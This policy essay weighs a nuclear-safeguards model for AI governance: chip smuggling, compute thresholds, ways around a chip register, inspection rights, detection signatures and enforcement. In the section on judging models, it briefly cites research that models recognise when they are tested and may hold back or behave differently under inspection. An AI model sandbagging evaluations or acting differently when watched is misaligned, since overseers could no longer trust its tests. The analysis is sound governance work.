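Defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn doubt that chips can take the place of nuclear material. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only when its members control something that nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Compute is AI's closest equivalent, they write, but smugglers move large numbers of chips, current suppliers will lose their lead, and better algorithms can partly replace hardware.

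The evidence on smuggling has grown since they wrote. Gomes cites an American case in which a network used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. Blacklisted Chinese universities also obtained Nvidia chips, according to records reported in Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026). US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's customer checks (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026). On 17 November 2026, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate what the company knew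 about smuggling (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026).

All this is strong evidence against relying on export controls, but weaker evidence against a register, because no international register exists yet. Under export controls, the seller checks the buyer before the sale. The controls also depend on someone being able to find out where the chips go afterwards, as Ansari points out, but they provide no way to do this. With a register, a buyer in Southeast Asia would have to show inspectors the servers it had bought. But the relabelled goods show that the identifier would have to be part of the chip, so that a smuggler could not just replace a sticker, and the most promising technique for this needs more research. A register could also show only that chips were missing and who had them last, and could not recover them.

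The suppliers' "temporary" lead could last a long time. In a 2026 comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Horowitz and Kahn are probably right that the lead will end eventually, but if it lasts into the 2030s, there may be enough time to put meters on most new chips.

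Their other argument is that no quantity of chips corresponds to having the bomb. Even one crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI's value rises by degrees, so a country with a slightly worse model is only slightly worse off. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

This is correct, but it does not rule out a threshold for inspection. Regulators often set thresholds for risks that increase gradually. European law, for instance, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and places extra duties on its developer. But a threshold for chips would be hard to keep at the right level, because it would reflect the state of AI research in a particular year, while the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is based on the physics of a chain reaction.

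### How many chips make a significant quantity?

Belfield's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations is a convenient place to start. The largest training runs have probably passed it already, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. Suppose a training run achieves 40% of that and lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

> 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

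Someone with 16,000 chips can finish the same training run in 180 days, whereas someone with 4 kg of plutonium, half a significant quantity, gets no closer to a bomb by waiting. An AI agency would therefore have to define its significant quantity as an amount of computing power over a period, and decide how long a concealed run it would tolerate.

Newer chips reduce the number. Nvidia's B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic most training uses, so about 14,000 would be enough. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, which it counts as 23 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same speed on paper. By that measure, the average new chip equals 3.9 H100s, and the significant quantity falls further, to about 8,200 chips. But the measure includes speed at very low-precision arithmetic, which training can use only in part.

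Better algorithms further reduce the number of chips needed, but estimates of how fast vary widely. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 32,000 H100s today will take about 3,600 in two years. Threefold is a middling assumption. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of between roughly threefold and fourfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, though it calls this method "quite unreliable". *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, quotes estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

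| Yearly fall in the compute needed | H100s needed after two years | B300s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 14,000 |
| 2-fold | 8,000 | 3,500 |
| 3-fold | 3,600 | 1,600 |
| 6-fold | 890 | 390 |
| 10-fold | 320 | 140 |
| 60-fold | 9 | 4 |

At threefold, the smuggling network in the American case would have moved more than a significant quantity.

The lower rows may be too alarming. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced past gains to particular innovations and concluded that most of them helped only because developers were also using more compute. It estimates a total improvement of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, but the gains that did not depend on scale were less than threefold over the whole period. If that is right, a group with a few hundred chips benefits much less from new algorithms than a leading developer does, and the number of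 chips required will fall more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The chips now needed for one 10^26 run are 0.16% of that total. A register with a 1% error, the same as the measurement uncertainty at a large plutonium plant, could miss enough chips for six such runs at once.

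Random checks can find missing chips without anyone having to look at all of them. Suppose M of the N chips on the register have gone. Baker's formula, adapted from earlier work by Yonadav Shavit, gives the number of chips that inspectors must ask to see for a probability p of finding at least one missing:

> n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

The world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips in July 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. If 32,000 of them were missing, inspectors would need only about 1,400 checks for a 90% chance of detecting the loss. If 3,600 were missing, they would need about 13,000 checks. For 320 missing chips, they would need 144,000, about as many items as Baker estimates the IAEA examines in its yearly inventories. The number of checks needed therefore depends heavily on how far better algorithms reduce the number of chips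 that matter, which an agency can neither control nor predict. The checks would also miss chips that a factory never declared, because inspectors would sample only from the register.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want experts to revise the threshold regularly, lowering it whenever a new model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. Lowering it seems unavoidable, but each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. *The Closing Window* accepts that the approach would probably become infeasible eventually, for example if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

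### Six ways around a count

The calculation so far assumes that a developer trains a model from scratch on its own new chips, all in one place. Developers have other options, and a register would work better for some of them than for others.

A developer could train a model across several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised their work only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can train the most advanced models. If they can, a developer could spread 32,000 chips across 20 buildings, with 1,600 in each, and a register that covered only very large data centres would omit them all. A register of individual chips would still list every chip and its owner, but it would not show that the chips were training the same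 model. Drafters should probably base the reporting limit on the number of chips each owner has, instead of the number in each building.

Rented capacity creates a different gap, since the owner of a chip may not be its user. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI. A register would list the cloud company and the building, but the agency would need billing records to identify the developer. A customer trying to avoid attention could divide the work among several providers. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM, an open model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have been trained under the guise of 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Since five companies own most of the chips, an agency that could compare their records would have a fair chance of noticing such a split. Detection would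 be harder with small firms that lease chips on to others. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

A company can also switch the same chips between training models and running them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. OpenAI used them both for research and to serve around a billion people. If it set aside 32,000 of them, less than 2% of the total, for an undeclared training run, the register would not change. Software can use patterns of power use and network traffic to tell whether chips are training models or running them. It did so with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody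 in those tests was trying to disguise what the chips were doing.

The compute used to run a model matters too, not only the compute used to train it. A model that works on a problem for longer can do things that its training compute would not predict, and a company with more chips can run more copies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A chip register would be quite informative here, because the number of chips limits how much anyone can run, whatever the model.

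Rapid growth in sales has reduced the problem of older chips but not removed it. The last two years' shipments make up a large majority of the total, according to *AI Chip Sales*. But even if older chips were only a tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents, they would be enough for about 60 runs of 10^26 operations. They will never have the new meters, and some have changed hands several times. A register could track new chips from the factory, but for old ones it would depend on what owners chose to declare when it opened. The IAEA faces the same difficulty whenever a state with an existing nuclear programme gives it a first inventory.

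China's own chips would be on the register only if China joined. They are a small share of the world total, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make chips equivalent to about 880,000 H100s in 2026, or 27 significant quantities. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but about as much as the largest site had in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's records. Horinger could theoretically complete a run of 10^26 operations in 36 days, compared with two and a half for Colossus 2, but would take longer in practice because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, a claim examined in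 *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

If China didn't join, the agency could still count the chips that foreign suppliers sold there, and there might be many of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If China joined, Huawei's chips would be no harder to count than Nvidia's, since they too come from a small number of factories.

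Open-weight models weaken the case for counting chips the most, because people can use them without training their own. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best of them about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. If a treaty limited training only at the companies that keep their weights private, its effect might last half a year. Horowitz and Kahn add that states have less reason to accumulate controlled chips if models slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes.

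A chip register would still show who had enough chips to train the next open model, so an agency could apply its rules before the developer published anything. It would also show who could run a published model for millions of users or as a large team of agents. It would not cover a person running a downloaded model on one good computer. Whether this gap is acceptable depends on the danger the drafters have in mind, because a register is reasonably well suited to preventing a race among a few large developers but poorly suited to keeping an existing capability from criminals.

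Drafters who rely on counting chips can test their plan with the same arithmetic. Suppose the register covers every owner with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents and is meant to catch any 90-day run that matches what 10^26 operations can achieve today. It will work for about three years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and for just under two if it falls sixfold. A proposal should give its own figures for the chip limit, the length of the run and the rate of progress, and name who can lower the limit when the rate turns out to be wrong. If that period is shorter than the time needed to negotiate the treaty and hire the inspectors, the limit is too high.

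## Finding what was not declared: inspection rights, signatures and inspectors

Inspectors cannot use a chip register to find chips that nobody registered. IAEA inspectors had the same problem with undeclared nuclear material until 1991, and Iraq exploited it for most of a decade.

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Most of its declared material was fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year, checked the fuel against Iraq's records, and found none missing. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and within months they had uncovered a weapons programme that employed thousands of people. Some of the secret uranium enrichment work had taken place at Tuwaitha, near the buildings they had been visiting for years. Routine inspections under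 the 1972 agreement cover only agreed points within declared plants, so the inspectors had had no right to check the neighbouring buildings.

Iraq also cheated at the declared reactors. It secretly made a few grams of plutonium there, and in late 1990 it planned to seize the reactor fuel for a bomb between two inspections. But better accounting of declared material would not have exposed the main programme, which Iraq had never declared. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, name undeclared sites and purchases from abroad as the loopholes that Iraq revealed. Afina and Lewis praise the agency's record with an exception for Iraq, but Iraq was the kind of case the system existed to prevent.

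### Correct declarations and complete ones

A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a government declares 12 data centres with 400,000 AI chips. Inspectors can confirm that the declaration is correct by visiting the 12 sites and counting the chips. To confirm that it is complete, they would have to be confident that there is no thirteenth site, which they cannot establish by counting chips at the declared sites.

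South Africa shows how much work it takes to check that a country has declared everything, even when the government helps. When South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, the IAEA had to judge whether the country's first inventory was complete. Inspectors went through years of operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium it had produced. In 1993 President de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them, which gave the inspectors more to reconstruct. An AI agency would face a similar job in any country whose developers have been training large models for years, and the records it needed might not have been kept.

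### What inspectors gained after Iraq

After 1991 the IAEA began to look for signs of work that a state had not declared. One new method was the environmental swab, in which an inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and a laboratory searches the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium far too small to see. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle with 20% means someone enriched it, either there or somewhere else. The particles are hard to clean away. In 2003 inspectors found some at an Iranian workshop that had just been renovated, though many of the particles had apparently arrived on second-hand equipment from Pakistan.

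The agency also started buying satellite images and collecting news reports, scientific papers and trade data. Satellites are now its main source on North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2009. In November 2026 Grossi reported that the country had extended an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

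These methods are of limited use without a right to follow up on the leads they produce. That right comes mainly from the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board of Governors approved in May 1997. The protocol came out of Programme 93+2, a reform the agency began in 1993 and hoped to finish in two years. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more than nuclear material, including its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. It must also report on the manufacture and export of sensitive nuclear technology, as NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) explains. If Iraq had been under these rules, it would have had to declare the building next door, and leaving it out would have been a violation.

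Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. Their access is more limited than the right to go anywhere at any time that people sometimes describe. The model text forbids the agency from checking the wider declarations mechanically or systematically. To visit places away from nuclear sites, the agency generally needs a question to resolve or a reason to take samples. If the state cannot provide access, it may offer another way to settle the matter.

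The text that the United States and Saudi Arabia have sent to the IAEA would give inspectors the protocol's speed but not its full reach. The Jerusalem Post reports that it copies the notice periods of two and 24 hours, but only for places on sites that the agreement already covers. Grossi said in September that the full protocol would be the "ideal setup", according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). Two hours' notice makes it harder to hide misuse at a declared site, but it would not have helped inspectors find Iraq's undeclared plants.

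The last change was in how the agency reaches its conclusions. Analysts used to judge each plant separately, but they now assess the state as a whole, comparing the government's declarations with inspectors' findings and information from other sources. If these are consistent, and the state has accepted both a comprehensive agreement and the model protocol, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The EU (2026) told the Board in June that the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still working on another 63. Almost thirty years after the model protocol, the agency can give its full assurance for only a little over half of the states with both agreements.

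Some governments disliked being judged in this way. Rockwood and colleagues recount that when the agency tried to develop the method further in the mid-2010s, several member states reacted so badly that they began to challenge measures in use since the early 1990s. In 2005, the Board had set up a committee to strengthen safeguards, but it ended two years later without agreeing on even the most modest proposals.

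Allison and Herzog argue that detection has improved in jumps, each after a crisis, while the technology that helps a state hide a weapons programme improves steadily because companies develop it for other purposes. In their simple model of this race, detection starts with a score of 50 and concealment with 20. They chose those numbers themselves, so the model illustrates their argument more than it tests it, but the history is persuasive without it. Iraq's programme came to light in 1991 and the Model Additional Protocol followed six years later, which was quick for treaty-making but would be very slow for AI.

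### The states outside the protocol

The Additional Protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2025, 138 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol in force, and 46 had only the comprehensive agreement, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a yearly review of nuclear disarmament. Guinea and Somalia have since joined the 138. Most of the 46 have little or nothing to inspect, but ten have nuclear facilities.

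| Position at the end of 2025 | States with nuclear facilities |
|---|---|
| Signed the protocol but had not brought it into force | Algeria, Belarus, Iran, Malaysia |
| Had taken no steps towards it | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Venezuela |

The list includes several of the countries that have most worried other governments. Iran applied the protocol provisionally for five years and stopped in February 2021. Progress elsewhere has slowed. Rockwood and colleagues had already counted 128 states with both agreements in March 2019.

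Nuclear exporters could have pushed harder for the protocol by refusing to sell to countries without it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of governments that coordinate their export rules, debated that condition for about a decade. In 2011 it settled on a weaker rule that covers only the technology for enrichment and for separating plutonium, and that for the time being accepts a regional inspection arrangement like the one Argentina and Brazil have. This is a discouraging precedent for plans such as Belfield's, in which chip exporters would insist on inspection, because the exporters of the most dangerous nuclear technology could not agree on a firm condition.

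The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with protocols in force. The six beyond the 138 are India and the five nuclear-weapon states. NTI notes that their versions differ significantly from the model and that the United States has no duty to declare any nuclear activities. Inspectors cannot search for undeclared work in a country that did not have to declare it. The IAEA therefore has more than thirty years' experience of looking for hidden programmes, but none of looking for them in the United States or China, where an AI agency would most need to look. The United States also took from June 1998 to January 2009 to bring its limited protocol into force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

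Exemptions for small states can also create a gap. The IAEA draws no conclusions about countries that keep the original small quantities protocol, and 13 still had it at the end of 2025. If an AI treaty includes a similar exemption, it should still let inspectors visit at short notice, because a country with no AI industry and cheap electricity would be a sensible place to hide a data centre.

### The traces an AI project leaves

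A model file has no equivalent of the "unique, measurable signatures" that Afina and Lewis attribute to nuclear materials. But training a frontier model is a large industrial operation, and outsiders can observe several parts of it.

Electricity use is the most obvious signature. The previous section's example of a significant quantity was 32,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 45 megawatts. Nearly all of that leaves the building as heat, through cooling equipment visible from above. A centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year may need only a few hundred kilowatts or less. At today's scale, a secret training run should be easier to find from a distance than a small secret enrichment plant.

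This advantage will shrink as algorithms improve. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, the same run would draw about 5 megawatts after two years. At tenfold a year, it would draw less than half a megawatt, roughly what a large supermarket uses. An agency could keep lowering its threshold, but that would not help satellites tell a small data centre from an office.

| Trace | What it could reveal | Why it might mislead |
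|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The most power a site can draw, and so roughly how many chips it could run | Spare capacity, other machinery, generators on site |
| Waste heat | Whether the site is busy | Other industry, or cooling by river water |
| Construction | A large site, months before the chips arrive | Ordinary data centres look much the same |
| Chip purchases | How many chips went to whom | Resale, leasing and smuggling |
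| Staff | Which specialists a project has hired | Commercial secrecy, remote work |
| Informants | What the project is for | Mistakes, grudges and deliberate lies |

Staff and informants are easy to underrate as sources because they involve no instruments. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. This method would be less useful for AI, since leading companies already keep much of their research secret. An agency might learn more from an informant inside a company than from any satellite. A proposal ought to include a confidential way for such people to report and some protection afterwards, which would cost very little.

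None of these traces is unique in Afina and Lewis's sense, because 45 megawatts of heat has dozens of innocent explanations, while plutonium dust has few. The traces also disappear. Inspectors can swab a laboratory months after work has stopped and still find particles, but a data centre cools soon after its operator switches off the chips, and the building keeps no residue of the computation. Afina and Lewis are therefore right that the evidence would be poorer, but wrong if they mean that there would be none.

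Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres covers less than half of the world's AI computing power. Most of the rest is presumably in smaller or less interesting buildings rather than secret ones. A government with its own satellites and a right to demand electricity records would do better than a research group, and it would probably need to. Allison and Herzog point to thermal satellites and software that searches trade records as promising tools for finding nuclear sites, and both could also help find data centres. They add that sites remain difficult to find automatically when someone is trying to disguise them.

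Their account of nuclear detection also suggests where an AI search would fail. Producing plutonium or enriched uranium usually requires a large plant or gives off detectable emissions. Turning the material into a weapon can be done in small laboratories that are hard to observe, so the nuclear system concentrates on the material. In AI, the large training run is the part outsiders can see. Fine-tuning a finished model for cyberattacks, or removing its safeguards, needs so little computing that it would be as hard to observe as the work in a small weapons laboratory. This weakness is tolerable in the nuclear system because a weapons laboratory is useless without the material, which is scarce. It would not be tolerable for an AI agency, since anyone can download an open model to start from.

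### From finding a data centre to judging a model

Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are computing. If the treaty limits the size of training runs, records and meters inside the building may be enough to check compliance. If it limits what models can do, inspectors also have to evaluate the finished model, which is a different kind of work from checking records and meters.

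Rost argues that this difference undermines the whole comparison with the IAEA. An inspector who counts centrifuges or measures isotopes need not be as capable as the people who built the plant. Rost thinks that judging an AI system's abilities does require comparable ability, and that a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but never that it lacks one. Rost's example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government and has reported on models that complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of a professional with more than ten years' experience. Rost also cites research in which models recognised with up to 80% accuracy that they were being tested. The institute sees unreleased models only when companies agree to show them.

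The claim about ability is too strong. A tester who couldn't break into a practice network can still confirm that a model has done so, and testers can use other AI models to help. The claim about absence is harder to answer, because when a model fails a test, it may lack the skill, the tester may have prompted it badly, or the model may have held back.

Nuclear inspectors cannot prove that a state has no undeclared programme either. When the IAEA concludes that there is none, it means that inspectors looked in enough places, with enough different methods, and found no sign of one. An AI agency could reach a similar conclusion about a model after many tests by different teams. The conclusion would be weaker, though, because a model might behave differently under inspection, whereas the isotopes in a uranium sample stay the same. The developer who trained the model will also usually know better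 than any inspector how to bring out its capabilities.

Drafters therefore have to choose whether to limit training compute, capabilities or both. Checking a limit on training compute requires inspectors who can read meters and records, which plenty of people could learn to do. A limit on capabilities is closer to what people fear, but checking it requires some of the best model testers in the world, and they would have to report their results as degrees of confidence. A proposal that uses both limits could use the size of a training run to determine which models receive the expensive tests.

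### Krawec's 24 tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers whether AI could have an equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. Most of the debate instead treats the agency as a single thing to copy or reject. Krawec takes no position on whether there should be an IAEA for AI, but assesses how hard each tool would be to build for AI, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start, and discusses three of the tools in detail.

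Krawec gives an open-source database for AI the highest rating, "highly feasible", because independent researchers could build it from public information without anyone's permission. It could collect model releases, research papers, patents, company announcements and shipping data on chips. The IAEA's version searches the web for keywords connected with the nuclear fuel cycle and adds new items twice a day. Software labels each item by country, facility and likely importance, and analysts assigned to particular countries then confirm or discard it. This takes them between five minutes and an hour a day.

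Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can send the IAEA information that their agreements do not require, such as extra trade data, and can report monthly or quarterly where the Additional Protocol requires only a yearly report. AI developers already do something similar by publishing system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec suggests adding incident reports, detailed results from attempts to make the model misbehave, and notice of any outside audits. Companies might agree to this to avoid stricter laws, but they could stop at any time.

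Hardware inventories get a low rating. Developers or data-centre operators would submit a confidential list of their chips, servers, memory, network equipment and cooling systems, much as a nuclear plant lists its material. Krawec considers the idea sound, but it depends on a central body with the power to demand the lists, and no such body exists.

These ratings measure how easily each tool could be started, not how much it would catch. A database of public information will contain very little about a project whose owners want to hide it, and a company that breaks the rules will not report itself. Only the lowest-rated of the three tools produces a declaration that inspectors could prove false. The IAEA had its inventories first and, after Iraq, added voluntary reports and open-source analysis to test whether the inventories were complete. AI governance seems likely to acquire these tools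 in the reverse order, so for some years it would have a good deal of supporting evidence but no declaration to compare it with.

Krawec's more useful recommendation may be the general one of collecting and comparing information from public sources, companies and outside measurements. Suppose an operator declares 20,000 H100s at a site, which should need about 28 megawatts. If satellite images show a substation built for 60 megawatts, the extra capacity could power another 23,000 chips, or the operator may be planning to expand. This evidence wouldn't be enough to accuse the operator of anything, but an agency could ask a precise question and send someone to check the answer, provided the treaty allows it.

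### The Uppsala proposal for an inspectorate

In April 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held a two-day research sprint where about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students worked with the centre's data on past treaties. One subject was who should do the checking. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports what one group found in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015.

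In bilateral treaties, the two sides nearly always inspect each other. For thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors from an international institution appear in only 4.9% of the bilateral mechanisms, against 47.4% of the multilateral ones. The group's explanation is that a hundred countries cannot arrange mutual visits as easily as two can, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

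The group calls this a strong precedent for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty. The contrast is striking, but 47.4% is still less than half. The percentages would fit 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones. These are small numbers, and mechanisms from the same treaty are hardly independent. The data also don't show whether the first AI treaty should be multilateral. If the United States and China reached a bilateral agreement, the usual practice would be for each to inspect the other.

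Ten clauses in the data forbid a party to interfere with the other side's national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites and other intelligence equipment, and seven forbid concealment. All 17 are in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would put such a clause in a multilateral AI treaty. This seems a good idea, because an agency without its own satellites will depend on tips from governments, and such tips are less of a threat to a government that may legally hide its data centres under a roof with no visible cooling.

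Their proposed inspectorate would be a new organisation. For its dealings with industry it would follow the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and for its technology the network of 337 facilities that listens for nuclear tests. It has three layers:

| Layer | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Gather data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, plus whatever companies volunteer |
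| On-site inspection | Visit the largest facilities routinely, and others after an anomaly or at a member's request |
| Automatic challenge | Start an inspection when computing data look suspicious, without waiting for a state to make an accusation |

The automatic challenge is the most original part. Some treaties let a member demand an inspection of another member, but governments have been unwilling to use this right against a country with a powerful friend. An automatic challenge would avoid this problem because a computer would raise the alarm instead of a government.

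However, an alarm that nobody takes a risk to raise may go off too often. Suppose the network checks 1,000 data centres once a month and wrongly flags 5% of them each time, producing 600 false alarms a year. If each one takes four inspectors two weeks, including travel and the report, the agency needs 4,800 inspector-weeks a year, more than the OPCW's staff of about 100 inspectors could supply. The agency would have to resolve most alarms with a telephone call or a request for records, and someone would have to decide which ones deserve a visit. Governments would then try to influence that person, so the automatic trigger reduces the political problem without removing it.

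Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge limits to the arms control comparison. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge danger, not just detect a banned substance. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW also earn only $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

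The difference in pay may be manageable. A hundred such engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, under a third of what the IAEA spends on verification. At $3 million each they would cost $300 million, which is a lot for an international agency but not for the governments concerned. The main obstacle is that international organisations have common salary scales, and few diplomats would vote to pay an inspector several times as much as the director. Many of the jobs also don't require a frontier engineer. Someone who checks seals, chip numbers and electricity bills could come from the same background as an IAEA inspector.

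Retaining experienced inspectors is another problem. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which the Uppsala group blames for a loss of expertise. Rockwood and colleagues list the IAEA's rotation of inspectors among its administrative difficulties, along with chronic underfunding. An inspector of AI companies who has to leave after seven years will probably go to work for one of them, and may start considering that move while still inspecting them.

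### Access, company secrets and staff

A proposal needs a rule for when inspectors may enter an undeclared site. The rule could require evidence of a specific inconsistency, as the Additional Protocol usually does, or an automatic alarm could be enough. The notice period has to depend on what an operator could remove or delete before inspectors arrive. No one can remove 32,000 chips from a building in 24 hours without attracting attention, so a day's notice is probably enough for counting chips. But an operator can stop a training run and delete its records in minutes, so shortening the notice period will not solve that problem. The agency would need sealed recorders already in place, which an undeclared site would not have.

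The need to protect company secrets will limit inspectors' access in practice. The Additional Protocol lets a state restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial information, as long as they can still answer the question they came to resolve. Drafters of an AI agreement would have to decide what a developer may withhold on the same terms. Model weights and training methods are reasonable candidates, but the number of chips and the total computation are not, because withholding them would defeat the purpose of the inspection. Drafters would also have to decide how much detail the agency's board receives, since its members may include the governments of countries where the developer's competitors are based.

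Secrecy also makes staffing harder. Under the 1972 nuclear agreement, a state can refuse individual inspectors. Under a similar rule for AI, the United States and China would surely refuse each other's engineers. Many of the people who understand frontier models live in those two countries, so the most important inspections might fall to a small group from everywhere else. A proposal should specify where inspectors will come from, what they will earn, and how long they must wait before working for a developer they have inspected.

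Drafters could test their answers on a hypothetical case in which a company that appears on no register has put 32,000 chips in a rented warehouse, in a country with no AI industry, and is six weeks into a 90-day training run. The drafters should be able to say which source of information would reveal the site first, which article of the treaty would let an inspector in, and whether the inspector could arrive before the run finished and recognise what was happening there.

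## Planning for a violation: what happens after inspectors report one

Suppose an inspector reaches the rented warehouse and finds the forbidden training run still going. In the nuclear system, the next step and most of the later ones are reports. The IAEA can tell governments that a state has broken its agreement, but it has very little power to do anything about it.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

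Under Article XII of the agency's Statute, inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to correct the violation and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the Board can stop the agency's aid, ask for equipment back and suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can go further, by imposing sanctions or authorising force. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that each government then has to apply the sanctions itself.

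Under the 1972 model agreement, the Board can report a state when the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons. Inspectors do not have to prove that the state is building a bomb, so a state that keeps them out can be reported even if nobody knows what it is hiding.

The Board usually decides by simple majority, and no member has a veto. A Security Council resolution needs votes in favour from nine of the 15 members, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it, so a complaint that passes the Board easily can still fail in the Council.

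### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea first let inspectors check its declaration in May 1992. It told them it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. Within months, the inspectors had reason to doubt this. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate, so the americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The North Korean samples pointed to several separations over about three years, so the country might have more plutonium than it had declared.

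The agency wanted to examine two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from this work. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection, which the 1972 agreement allows when routine visits cannot settle a question. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

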